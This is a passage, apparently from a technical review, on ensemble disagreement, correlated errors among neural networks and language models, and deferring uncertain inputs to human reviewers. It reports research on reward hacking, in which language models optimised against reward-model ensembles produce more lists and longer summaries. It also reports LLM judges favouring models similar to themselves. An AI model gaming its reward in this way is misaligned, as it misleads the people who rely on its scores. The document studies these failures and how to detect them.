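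## Training the members to disagree

Mixing architectures and datasets makes members differ indirectly, but an engineer can also add a term to the training loss that directly rewards disagreement. Rewarding disagreement on the training data usually makes ensembles of large image classifiers less accurate. Rewarding it on separate, unlabelled inputs can stop the members from all relying on the same shortcut, but only if those inputs include cases where the shortcut and the true rule give different answers.

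### Adding disagreement to the loss

Let D be the average member loss minus the ensemble's loss. For squared error, the ambiguity decomposition shows that D is exactly the members' disagreement. Training then minimizes

$$\text{average member loss}-\beta D.$$

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary independent training. Setting it to 1 trains the members jointly on the ensemble's loss alone, which is what the engineer cares about. Negative values discourage disagreement.

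The ensemble's loss equals the average member loss minus D. Increasing D therefore lowers the ensemble's loss by the same amount if the average member loss stays the same, but rewarding D during training often makes the members worse.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 classification ensembles on four image datasets, using D and three other measures of disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 small-network ensembles. Of 134 large-network ensembles, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on 29%. Discouraging disagreement hurt most small-network ensembles, but 74% of large-network ensembles did as well or better. Accuracy on the shifted images of CIFAR-10.1 followed the same pattern. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.1% at β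 = 0.5 and 70.2% at β = 0.9.

Later work has not overturned this result. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) says it is debated whether explicit diversity terms benefit large models. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) used larger starting weights to make ensembles of image-generating diffusion models more diverse, and found that this alone did not improve them.

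### Why splitting right answers does harm

Most of a large classifier's predictions are confident and correct. Suppose two members each give the correct label a probability of 0.98. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the highest probabilities they can give while differing by 0.30 are 1.00 and 0.70, which lowers their average to 0.85. Two members that both give 0.50 can move to 0.65 and 0.35 without changing their average.

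| Probabilities of the correct label | Average | Ensemble loss | Average member loss | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 1.00 and 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.163 | 0.178 | 0.016 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.740 | 0.047 |

The same gap multiplies the ensemble's loss by eight for the confident pair and leaves it unchanged for the unsure pair.

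For β between 0 and 1, the loss on a training image is lowest when both members give the correct label a probability of 1, so it does not favour splitting the confident pair. The disagreement that members learn in training does harm when it carries over to new images. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which members disagreed most after this training. That is unsurprising, since a reward that made members disagree only on their mistakes would amount to a perfect error detector. Small networks showed the same pattern, but disagreement does them less harm because more of their predictions are unsure or wrong.

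Regression predictions have no upper limit like the one on probabilities, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Rewarding disagreement did help large regression ensembles in some of the study's tests.

The study did not test rules for deferring to a person. But its results suggest that training the members to disagree would send more predictions that are already correct for human review, which takes time even when it also exposes some errors.

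### Learner collusion

Joint training (β = 1) does even worse. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, compared it with independent training for eight architectures on ImageNet. Joint training lowered accuracy for all eight, by 4 to 14 percentage points. For an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 62.7%.

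They explain this as learner collusion, in which members can inflate D with errors that cancel in the average. Suppose two members predict 11 and 13 for a true value of 12. Adding 50 to the first member's output and subtracting 50 from the second's gives 61 and −37. The average is still 12, but D rises from 1 to 2,401. The average member loss rises by the same amount, so at β = 1 the training loss doesn't change. At β = 0.9 the loss would rise from 0.1 to 240, which explains why the problem appears only as β approaches 1.

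Jeffares and colleagues looked for such offsets in regression ensembles on four tabular datasets. Near β = 1, disagreement on test data often grew much larger than the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting a constant from each member's output, without changing the ensemble's average, typically removed about half of this disagreement. Dropping a few members at random also raised the error sharply, as expected if the members' offsets had been canceling each other out. Because a constant offset is the same on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the disagreement it creates can't help a deference rule tell them apart.

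Researchers disagree about whether collusion explains the loss of accuracy. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) points out that the joint loss does not reward opposing offsets, because the average member loss rises as fast as D. In that study, a similar form of joint training succeeded at decoding speech from several trials of brain recordings. *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (2026) found that minimizing a mixture of the joint and independent losses gave a lower joint loss, even on the training data, than minimizing the joint loss alone, which suggests that joint training is hard to optimize. Jeffares and colleagues instead saw a wider gap between training and test loss, which suggests overfitting. Both problems may occur, in different settings or together.

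### Different predictions beyond the training examples

Premise 1 requires members to agree on familiar inputs, so a better target for the reward is what they do elsewhere. Ross and colleagues do this with a penalty on the members' input gradients. A gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast a member's output changes as each input feature changes. The method adds to the usual loss, for every pair of members,

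$$\lambda\,E_x\big[\cos^2\big(\nabla f_1(x),\nabla f_2(x)\big)\big],$$

which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. Two members can then give the same answer at a training example but change in unrelated ways as the input moves away from it. The method needs no extra data.

The table compares it with ordinary random starts on the study's five real datasets. The ensembles again train on the inner half of the data and are tested on the outer half. AUROC here measures how well the ensemble separates the two labels.

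| Dataset | AUROC, random starts | AUROC, gradient penalty | Error correlation, random starts | Error correlation, gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SPECTF | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Electricity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The penalty greatly reduced error correlation on all five datasets, but accuracy improved clearly on only two.

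Members can differ without any of them being correct, as the two-feature example shows. The members train on inputs (3s, s) with label s, and the correct answer for (3, −1) is −1. A linear model's gradient is its weight vector, so the penalty is zero for two members with perpendicular weights. The weights (1/3, 0) and (0, 1) fit the training data and are perpendicular, and they predict 1 and −1 for (3, −1), so one member is correct. The weights (0.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) also fit the data and are perpendicular, but they predict 1.4 and 0.2, which both have the wrong sign.

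D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, push members apart during training. If $f_i$ lists member i's predictions on a batch of inputs, the similarity of two members is

$$k_{ij}=e^{-\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert^2/h},$$

where h sets the range of the push. Each training step improves a member's fit while reducing the logarithm of its total similarity to all members. With infinitely many members, this kind of repulsion leads to the Bayesian posterior. They also tried repulsion between weights, but members with very different weights can compute the same function.

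Their results on images were mixed. On CIFAR-10, one version that pushed predictions apart raised the AUROC of disagreement for detecting house numbers from 0.736 to 0.758, but lowered the AUROC of total uncertainty from 0.843 to 0.791 and accuracy from 85.6% to 84.9%. One likely reason is that they applied the repulsion to training inputs. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that this inflates uncertainty where a model should be confident. It recommends applying repulsion to unlabelled unfamiliar inputs, or to images altered so heavily that their labels no longer apply. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) similarly trains several output layers to agree on clean satellite images and disagree on blurred ones.

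Repulsion has been more clearly useful in physics. *Repulsive Ensembles for Bayesian Inference in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) found that an ordinary ensemble vastly underestimated its uncertainty about the motion of a damped oscillator, while repulsive ensembles estimated their uncertainty better and were similarly accurate. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), researchers now use repulsive ensembles in particle physics and cosmology.

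### Using unlabelled inputs to break a shortcut

If an engineer has unlabelled inputs from the new setting, training can ask for disagreement on exactly those inputs. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduced a method of this kind called D-BAT, in a paper that shares the title *Agree to Disagree* with Wang and Wang's. For two labels it works as follows:

1. Train the first network on the labelled data in the usual way.
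2. Collect unlabelled inputs on which the members should disagree.
3. Train a second network on the same labelled data, adding a penalty for agreeing with the first network on each unlabelled input.
4. Train any further networks the same way, penalizing agreement with all the earlier ones.
5. Average the networks' predictions, or use some labelled examples from the new setting to choose one network.

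If the two networks give the first label probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the penalty on an unlabelled input is

$$-\alpha\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big).$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that labels drawn from the two predictions differ. With α = 1 and $p_1=0.9$, the penalty is 1.71 if $p_2$ is also 0.9 and 0.20 if $p_2$ is 0.1.

In the two-feature example, the first member has weights (0.3, 0.1) and predicts 0.8 for (3, −1). If that input is in the unlabelled data, a second member trained to disagree must predict a negative value there while still fitting $3w_1+w_2=1$. This requires $w_2>0.5$, so the second member relies much more on the correct feature than the first does. The members now agree on familiar inputs and disagree where the shortcut misleads, as the argument for trusting disagreement requires.

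Pagliardini and colleagues tested the method on digits whose colour reveals the label in training but is random in testing. An ordinary network reached 12.3% accuracy, and the better of two D-BAT networks reached 90.2%. The table gives other results, including a test on tumour images from a hospital that did not supply training data. The last column gives results for unlabelled inputs that differ from the test data. For the vehicles, for instance, these inputs combine digits with photographs of other things, such as frogs and cats.

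| Test | Ordinary network | D-BAT, unlabelled test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, with digits as shortcut | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Vehicles, with digits as shortcut | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours, new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

D-BAT also made ensembles less confident on unfamiliar images. After training on five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as unlabelled data, ordinary ensembles of four gave many CIFAR-100 images a top probability above 0.9. For D-BAT ensembles, most top probabilities were below 0.7. Their accuracy on familiar images was 91.2%, compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles.

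*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses one network with several output layers, or heads. Its method, DivDis, trains the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled inputs. Lee, Yao and Finn prefer independence to maximum disagreement because a head that reverses all of another's answers still relies on the same feature. A person then labels a few inputs, usually 16, on which the heads differ most, and the engineer keeps the most accurate head.

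They tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In the training photographs, the background, land or water, always matched the type of bird. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was 82.4% accurate, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. Choosing the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, presumably because both members relied on the background. A gradient penalty similar to that of Ross and colleagues did no better, at 33.4%.

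With a deference rule, the engineer doesn't have to choose a member in advance. When two members confidently contradict each other, the rule passes the input to a person, whose answer also shows which member was right. The person has to handle every such input until the engineer uses those answers to choose a member or retrain.

### When the unlabelled inputs are the wrong ones

How well D-BAT and DivDis work depends on how often the shortcut gives the right answer in the unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that D-BAT works best when the shortcut is always wrong there, and DivDis when it is right half the time. Away from these values, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, even assuming that someone always picks the best member. D-BAT rewards disagreement on every unlabelled input,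 including those where the first network is right. If the shortcut is right on all of them, neither method can separate it from the true rule.

The second-best choice of architecture and pretraining scored 10 to 20 points below the best, and adding members did not close the gap. On the bird photographs, D-BAT's best member stayed at 57.1% accuracy when the ensemble grew from two members to five.

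Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose the right answers to two questions are both A, and three members answer BB, BA and AB. Any two members agree on at most one question, but each member also gets at most one right. For N questions with two possible answers each, there can be 2N − 1 such members, none more accurate than guessing.

An engineer who does not foresee the shift may collect unlabelled inputs that make the ensemble's errors worse. Suppose the inputs in the two-feature example are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which lack the shortcut. The first member predicts 0.1 for (0, 1), so a second member disagrees if its second weight is negative. Weights of (0.4, −0.2) meet this condition and fit the training data. But for (3, −1), where the shortcut is misleading, the members predict 0.8 and 1.4. Both predictions have the wrong sign, and training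 for disagreement has moved the second member further from the right answer.

A network can also satisfy the penalty without learning a new rule. If the unlabelled inputs are easy to distinguish from the training inputs, it can keep using the shortcut on the training inputs and give different answers on the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning different features. This may happen with artificially blurred images. Training each new member more heavily on the mistakes of earlier ones requires no unlabelled data, but *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a shortcut that fits the training data perfectly leaves no mistakes to learn from.

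Robotics engineers can simulate unfamiliar conditions. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, train an ensemble of critics, networks that estimate future reward. The critics learn to match their training targets on data from an ordinary simulation and to miss them on data from a simulation with altered physics, which is meant to make them disagree on the altered data. The engineer measures their disagreement on a small set of recordings from the real setting. If it exceeds a threshold, the engineer adds the altered data to the ordinary training data, varies the simulation more widely, and continues training. The robot is ready for use only once disagreement falls below the threshold. This check can reveal a real condition that the simulations left out, but only if the critics happen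 to disagree about it.

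## Shared errors in large pretrained models

Most of the ensembles described so far use networks small enough to train from scratch many times. Large models are expensive to train, so ensemble members often start from the same model, pretrained on a large general dataset, or come from companies that trained them on much the same web text.

Larger networks disagree less, but they also make fewer errors, so size alone does not clearly make shared errors worse. Shared pretraining is a better-documented problem. Ensemble members that share a pretraining run differ less than those that don't, and even language models from different companies choose the same wrong answer far more often than would be expected by chance.

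### Why larger networks disagree less

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST and made their layers progressively wider. Accuracy hardly changed, but the networks in each ensemble disagreed less, both on digits and on unfamiliar images of clothing and house numbers.

Kirsch hypothesizes that wide networks are implicit ensembles. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, so a wide network may already be averaging many different sub-networks. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and averaging within each one would hide most of the variation.

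Suppose that, on one input, half of all possible members predict 0.9/0.1 and the other half predict 0.1/0.9. The table shows how the entropy split, in bits, changes when each "member" is the average of a random group of networks.

| Networks per group | Total uncertainty | Average group uncertainty | Disagreement between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
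| 12 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into 24 groups of one, then into 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less with one another on photographs of house numbers, and their disagreement became slightly less useful for distinguishing those photographs from familiar images. Regrouping does not change the average prediction of all 24 networks, so a rule based on total uncertainty would be unaffected.

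To look for hidden ensembles in single networks, Kirsch selected ten subsets of weights from one very wide MNIST network, choosing them to fit the training data while differing from one another as much as possible. The resulting sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width. Kirsch also split pretrained image classifiers by removing the step that averages over regions of the image, so that each region gave its own prediction. For ResNets, disagreement between regions generally identified unreliable predictions better than the original network's entropy did, but much of this advantage disappeared after temperature scaling.

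These results fit the hypothesis but, as Kirsch acknowledges, do not prove it. The search for sub-networks rewarded difference, so it may have created some of the observed disagreement. Kirsch also cites a theory in which infinitely wide networks all learn the same function regardless of their random initialization. That is true only if the untrained networks' outputs have no effect on the learned function. In the wide-network formula given earlier, members start from different functions, so they can still disagree away from the training data.

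Low disagreement has possible causes other than model size. Vieira and colleagues found very little disagreement among graph networks of ordinary size, and Young proved that longer training can remove disagreement without removing the uncertainty.

### How much of the decline comes from the measure

Part of the decline comes from the entropy split itself. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an ensemble is very confident, disagreement can make up only a small part of its total uncertainty. With two labels, the largest possible share occurs when all members but one are certain of the same label and the last is slightly unsure. If the last of five members gives the other label a probability of 0.1, the total is 0.141 bits and disagreement makes up 34% of it. If that probability is 0.01, the total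 is 0.021 bits and the share is 22%. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so this share tends to fall even if nothing else changes, although adding members raises the limit.

Christensen and colleagues also trained ensembles of networks with between 4 million and 41 million weights. Disagreement between members made up only about 20% of total uncertainty in the largest, but larger networks were better at detecting images from classes left out of training. Kirsch likewise found that wider networks trained on MNIST digits were slightly better at detecting images of clothing. Disagreement can therefore rank inputs well even when it is small, although a threshold chosen for a smaller network may be too high for a larger one.

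Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared disagreement with the error that members share. They divided a language model's avoidable loss into the part that averaging several models removes, which reflects their disagreement, and the part that remains. For models with N weights, both parts fell roughly as a power of N. In one family of models that differed only in seed, they were proportional to

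$$N^{-0.162}\ \text{(disagreement)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad N^{-0.240}\ \text{(remaining loss)}.$$

A model ten times larger therefore has 31% less disagreement but 42% less avoidable loss. The other families showed the same pattern, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the avoidable loss as models grew. This counts against the idea that size alone makes shared errors worse. However, the result depends on an estimate of the lowest achievable loss, and it is an average over all text, so it could hide shared errors on particular kinds of input.

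Disagreement was higher on specialized text such as chess games and chemical formulas, as premise 2 predicts. It was lower when models shared more of their training before separating, again following a power law. This agrees with the earlier finding that members fine-tuned from one checkpoint tend to stay in the same loss basin.

### Reward models with shared pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of shared pretraining on reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. A reward model scores a language model's answers, usually after learning from people's choices between pairs of answers. Engineers use the scores to choose among several answers or to train the language model further. Either process can favour answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, a problem known as reward hacking.

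One study pretrained five models that differed only in random seed, which also determined the sample of text each was trained on. Each model was then fine-tuned five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 had similar accuracy on data similar to their training data. But when used to choose the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time.

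The researchers then used ensembles of five reward models to select summaries of online posts. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to an unselected one from the same language model.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

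The larger reward model was trained on the same human choices, so it may share some of the ensemble's errors. Judgments from a language model that was not trained on those choices also favoured the ensemble with different pretraining seeds on this task. For answers from a digital assistant, these judgments showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

Different pretraining seeds did not prevent reward hacking. Training language models to score highly with the ensemble raised the share of assistant answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries of online posts doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which leaves fewer opportunities for error. Training with individual ensemble members produced similar changes.

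Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the answers so far from the human preference data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. This directly violates premise 3 and is hard to avoid, because training towards a high score favours the answers that every member overrates.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models from different companies might vary more than models that differ only in seed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The last three rows give the estimated change in this rate, in percentage points, for pairs with the stated feature.

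| | HuggingFace | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer | 42.3% | 60% |
| Chance rate | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Company and architecture explain only a small part of the overlap. On HuggingFace, the study estimates that two models of average accuracy that share neither still choose the same answer on about 40% of the questions both get wrong, three times the chance rate. Two HELM models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, did so on 99.9% of such questions.

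Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with capability on both benchmarks, as measured by CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy. The trend was stronger for models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary tests suggest that switching from the transformer architecture to Mamba may not be enough to make mistakes more varied.

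Shared errors also make it harder for one language model to check another. Goel and colleagues found that a model grading free-text answers without an answer key gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* explains that this can happen when a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading and so marks the wrong answer as correct.

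### Forecasts, legal questions and repeated answers

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act almost like a single forecaster. The study's error measure inflates this correlation. It subtracts the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast, so every unpredictable outcome pushes all the models' errors in the same direction.

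Suppose that half the outcomes are yes and that forecasters guess independently around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to each error and each forecaster's own guess contributes 0.04, so the correlation between two forecasters' errors is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.04}\approx 0.86,$$

although their guesses have nothing in common. A clearer sign of shared bias in Spiro's data is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

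Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option legal questions. They report that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They don't give the rate of agreement expected by chance, which depends on how they counted. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models picking at random among the three wrong options would average 67%.

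A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten points more accurate than the average model, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. An engineer who knows which model is best should use it, but identifying it requires questions with known answers.

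Models can also fail together because they receive the same misleading information. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models that decided how prediction markets had turned out. Each was about 82% accurate. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with about 18% if their errors were independent. The study attributes such failures mainly to ambiguous, incomplete or misleading evidence retrieved for the question.

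A model asked the same question several times tends to repeat the same mistakes, though this is cheaper than using several models. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 in such samples. Even at 0.53, the effective-size formula implies that any number of answers is worth fewer than two independent ones. Voting can still work if the wrong answers are scattered among many options. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to reduce the correlation in competition mathematics by telling the model to use a different reasoning strategy for each attempt, but this did not improve voting.

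### Why their errors coincide

Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the answers of 37 language models to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. All 37 were marked wrong on 160 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and for six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct, so near-unanimous "errors" need checking by hand. But flawed keys cannot explain most of the overlap, because Bradley found that the key was usually right and that every pair of models shared more wrong answers than chance would predict.

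Another possibility is that stronger models fail only on the hardest questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option. Suppose models pick at random among nine wrong options when they miss an ordinary question, but always pick the same wrong option when they miss a trick question. Two weak models that both miss 40 ordinary questions and 20 trick questions give the same wrong answer on 41% of them. Two strong models that both miss 5 ordinary questions and 15 trick questions agree on 78%. Agreement nearly doubles even though the strong models pick wrong options the same way as the weak ones on each kind of question.

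Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main cause. But a question can be hard without having a tempting wrong option. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for tempting options. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match. Shared errors were still more common than expected on average across ten benchmarks. But their adjustment uses each model's overall error rate, so some of the remaining excess may come from questions that are hard for every model.

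Common training data and methods probably explain much of the rest, but the evidence cannot separate their effects. Spiro suggests that overlapping web text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures are causes, but does not test them individually. The leaderboard studies compare finished models, in which all these factors vary together. Eisenstein and colleagues controlled pretraining, but all their models learned from the same source of text, so their experiment cannot show how much different data would have helped.

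### Mixtures that still help

Tieman and Markou also found that models share more errors when their answers have similar text patterns. They measured this similarity by how much smaller two models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts became when compressed together, since texts with similar patterns compress well together. They then removed the part that came only from how often each character appeared. Across the ten benchmarks, the excess of shared errors was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The association held on every benchmark after they adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. An engineer could use this measure to choose models without labelled questions.

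The most accurate models do not always make the best ensemble. In an example from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), an ensemble with an average accuracy of 81% got a biology question wrong because nearly all its GPT models made the same error. An ensemble from several model families answered correctly, despite an average accuracy of 72%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that a less accurate image model could improve a stronger one if it had learned from different data.

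Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested whether better weights could use the differences between models. Fifteen language models estimated the probability of events from prediction markets. Douven used 160 earlier questions to learn how much weight to give each model, then tested the weights on 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. Plain averaging had a Brier score of 0.313 (lower is better). The learned weights scored 0.241, better than any single model.

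The improvement is real but modest, given that always answering 50% scores 0.25. The learned weights beat plain averaging on only 46 of the 94 questions, so the gain came from large improvements on some of them. Models whose errors were less correlated with the others' tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), while accuracy was almost unrelated to weight. With only 15 models, a correlation that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Nine of the models had negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Learning the weights requires past questions with known answers, and the weights may stop working if the pattern of errors changes.

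## What shared errors mean for deferring on disagreement

Premise 4 of the argument for trusting disagreement is that deferring on disagreement catches most errors. Whether that is true depends on how many of an ensemble's errors are unanimous.

### A worked example

The earlier five-member example of Eckhardt and Lee's argument can be extended to yes-or-no answers on 10,000 inputs. Each member is wrong on 2% of the 9,000 easy inputs and 90% of the 1,000 hard ones. The ensemble gives the majority's answer, but sends the input to a person if any member disagrees.

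If each member is wrong with probability θ, the chance of dissent is

$$1-\theta^5-(1-\theta)^5.$$

The five members disagree on 9.6% of easy inputs and 41% of hard ones, so the rule flags about 865 easy inputs and 410 hard ones. The majority is wrong on about 990 inputs, nearly all of them hard. The rule sends only about 400 of these errors (40%) to the person. The other 590 pass without review because all five members agree on the wrong answer. The majority was already right on about two thirds of the inputs that the person reviews.

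Unanimity is much weaker evidence here than it would be if errors were independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the chance that a unanimous answer from M independent advisers, each right with probability p, is correct:

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^M}.$$

Members in the example are right 89.2% of the time on average. If they failed independently, a unanimous answer would be wrong about once in 38,000 cases, but it is wrong about once in 15.

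Adding members helps, at a price. The table gives rounded figures for other versions of the example.

| Members and rule | Sent to a person | Majority errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, any dissent | 1,275 | 990 | 400 | 590 |
| Twenty, any dissent | 3,870 | 1,000 | 880 | 120 |
| Twenty, at least two on each side | 1,150 | 1,000 | 610 | 390 |
| Twenty, any dissent, members always wrong on hard inputs | 2,990 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

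Deferring whenever any of twenty members dissents catches 88% of the errors but also flags a third of the easy inputs. Sasahara and colleagues show that this is unavoidable even with independent advisers, because in a large panel of imperfect advisers at least one will almost always dissent. The rule in the third row, which ignores lone dissenters, makes better use of the extra members. It catches more errors than five members do and sends fewer inputs to the person.

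All of this depends on each member having a 10% chance of being right on a hard input. If that chance were 1%, the ensemble would need 69 members to produce dissent on half the hard inputs, and with that many members the rule would flag three quarters of the easy ones. If every member is always wrong on the hard inputs, adding members doesn't help.

### Two classifiers that sort security alerts

*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in a system that sorts records of network traffic into four levels of severity. Its two members are a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses the labels of the five most similar training records. Neither is a deep network, but both learned from the same data and input features, as the members of a deep ensemble usually do.

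On 82,332 test records, each of the two members was wrong on just under 20%. Both were wrong on 13.4%, about 3.5 times the rate expected if their errors were independent (φ = 0.61). They gave the same wrong answer on 9,722 records, or about 88% of their joint errors.

When the members disagree, the system uses the more severe of their two answers. The system made 17,000 errors, 57% of them when the members agreed. A rule that sent every disagreement to a person would have sent 14% of the records, which contained 43% of the errors.

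The most dangerous errors are those that underestimate severity. McDonnell and colleagues report that 91% of these occurred when the members agreed. This figure makes disagreement look less useful than it was, because it excludes underestimates the system had already corrected by choosing the more severe answer. Their other figures imply that, before this correction, about 41% of underestimates occurred when the members agreed.

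McDonnell and colleagues also compared a lighter random forest with a heavier one that had more trees and fewer input features. The heavier forest was slightly more accurate (80.7% against 80.3%), but disagreement fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of records, and the share of errors made when members agreed rose from 55.5% to 57.2%. Underestimates rose from 1.8% to 2.2% of records. On hospital readmission data, the same measures moved in the same direction, by less than half a percentage point each. They conclude that disagreement becomes a worse safeguard as members improve. Two comparisons with such small changes only weakly support a general rule, but they show that a more accurate member can weaken the safeguard.

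Replacing the nearest-neighbour classifier with a support vector machine lowered φ to 0.52 on the network data and made underestimates rarer. On the hospital data, the same change raised φ from 0.28 to 0.70 and made underestimates more common. An engineer therefore can't tell from the type of classifier alone whether a new member will make different errors.

### Agents that defer to a mentor

Theorists have proved that some agents can defer safely. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that learns from rewards and can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a person. It considers many hypotheses about how the world works, and gives each a weight for how plausible it is given the data so far. At every step it does the following:

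1. Take the most plausible hypotheses until their combined weight exceeds a set level β, such as 0.99.
2. Find the plan whose expected reward is highest in the worst case among those hypotheses, and call that reward Y.
3. Draw one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculate the reward X that this mentor would expect in this world.
4. Defer if Y is zero or if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive margin. Otherwise, follow the plan.

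The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. If β is high enough, it also probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. These results assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are both among the weighted hypotheses.

The safety proof shows how the assumption works. Take an event E, such as a certain kind of accident, that has never happened. The agent's list of hypotheses contains the true world and also a twin of it, which is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No data can separate the two before E happens, so the twin's weight stays at a fixed fraction c of the true hypothesis's weight. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is always among the hypotheses that the agent considers, and every plan that causes E has a worst-case reward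 of zero. With w as the initial weight of the true world, the probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

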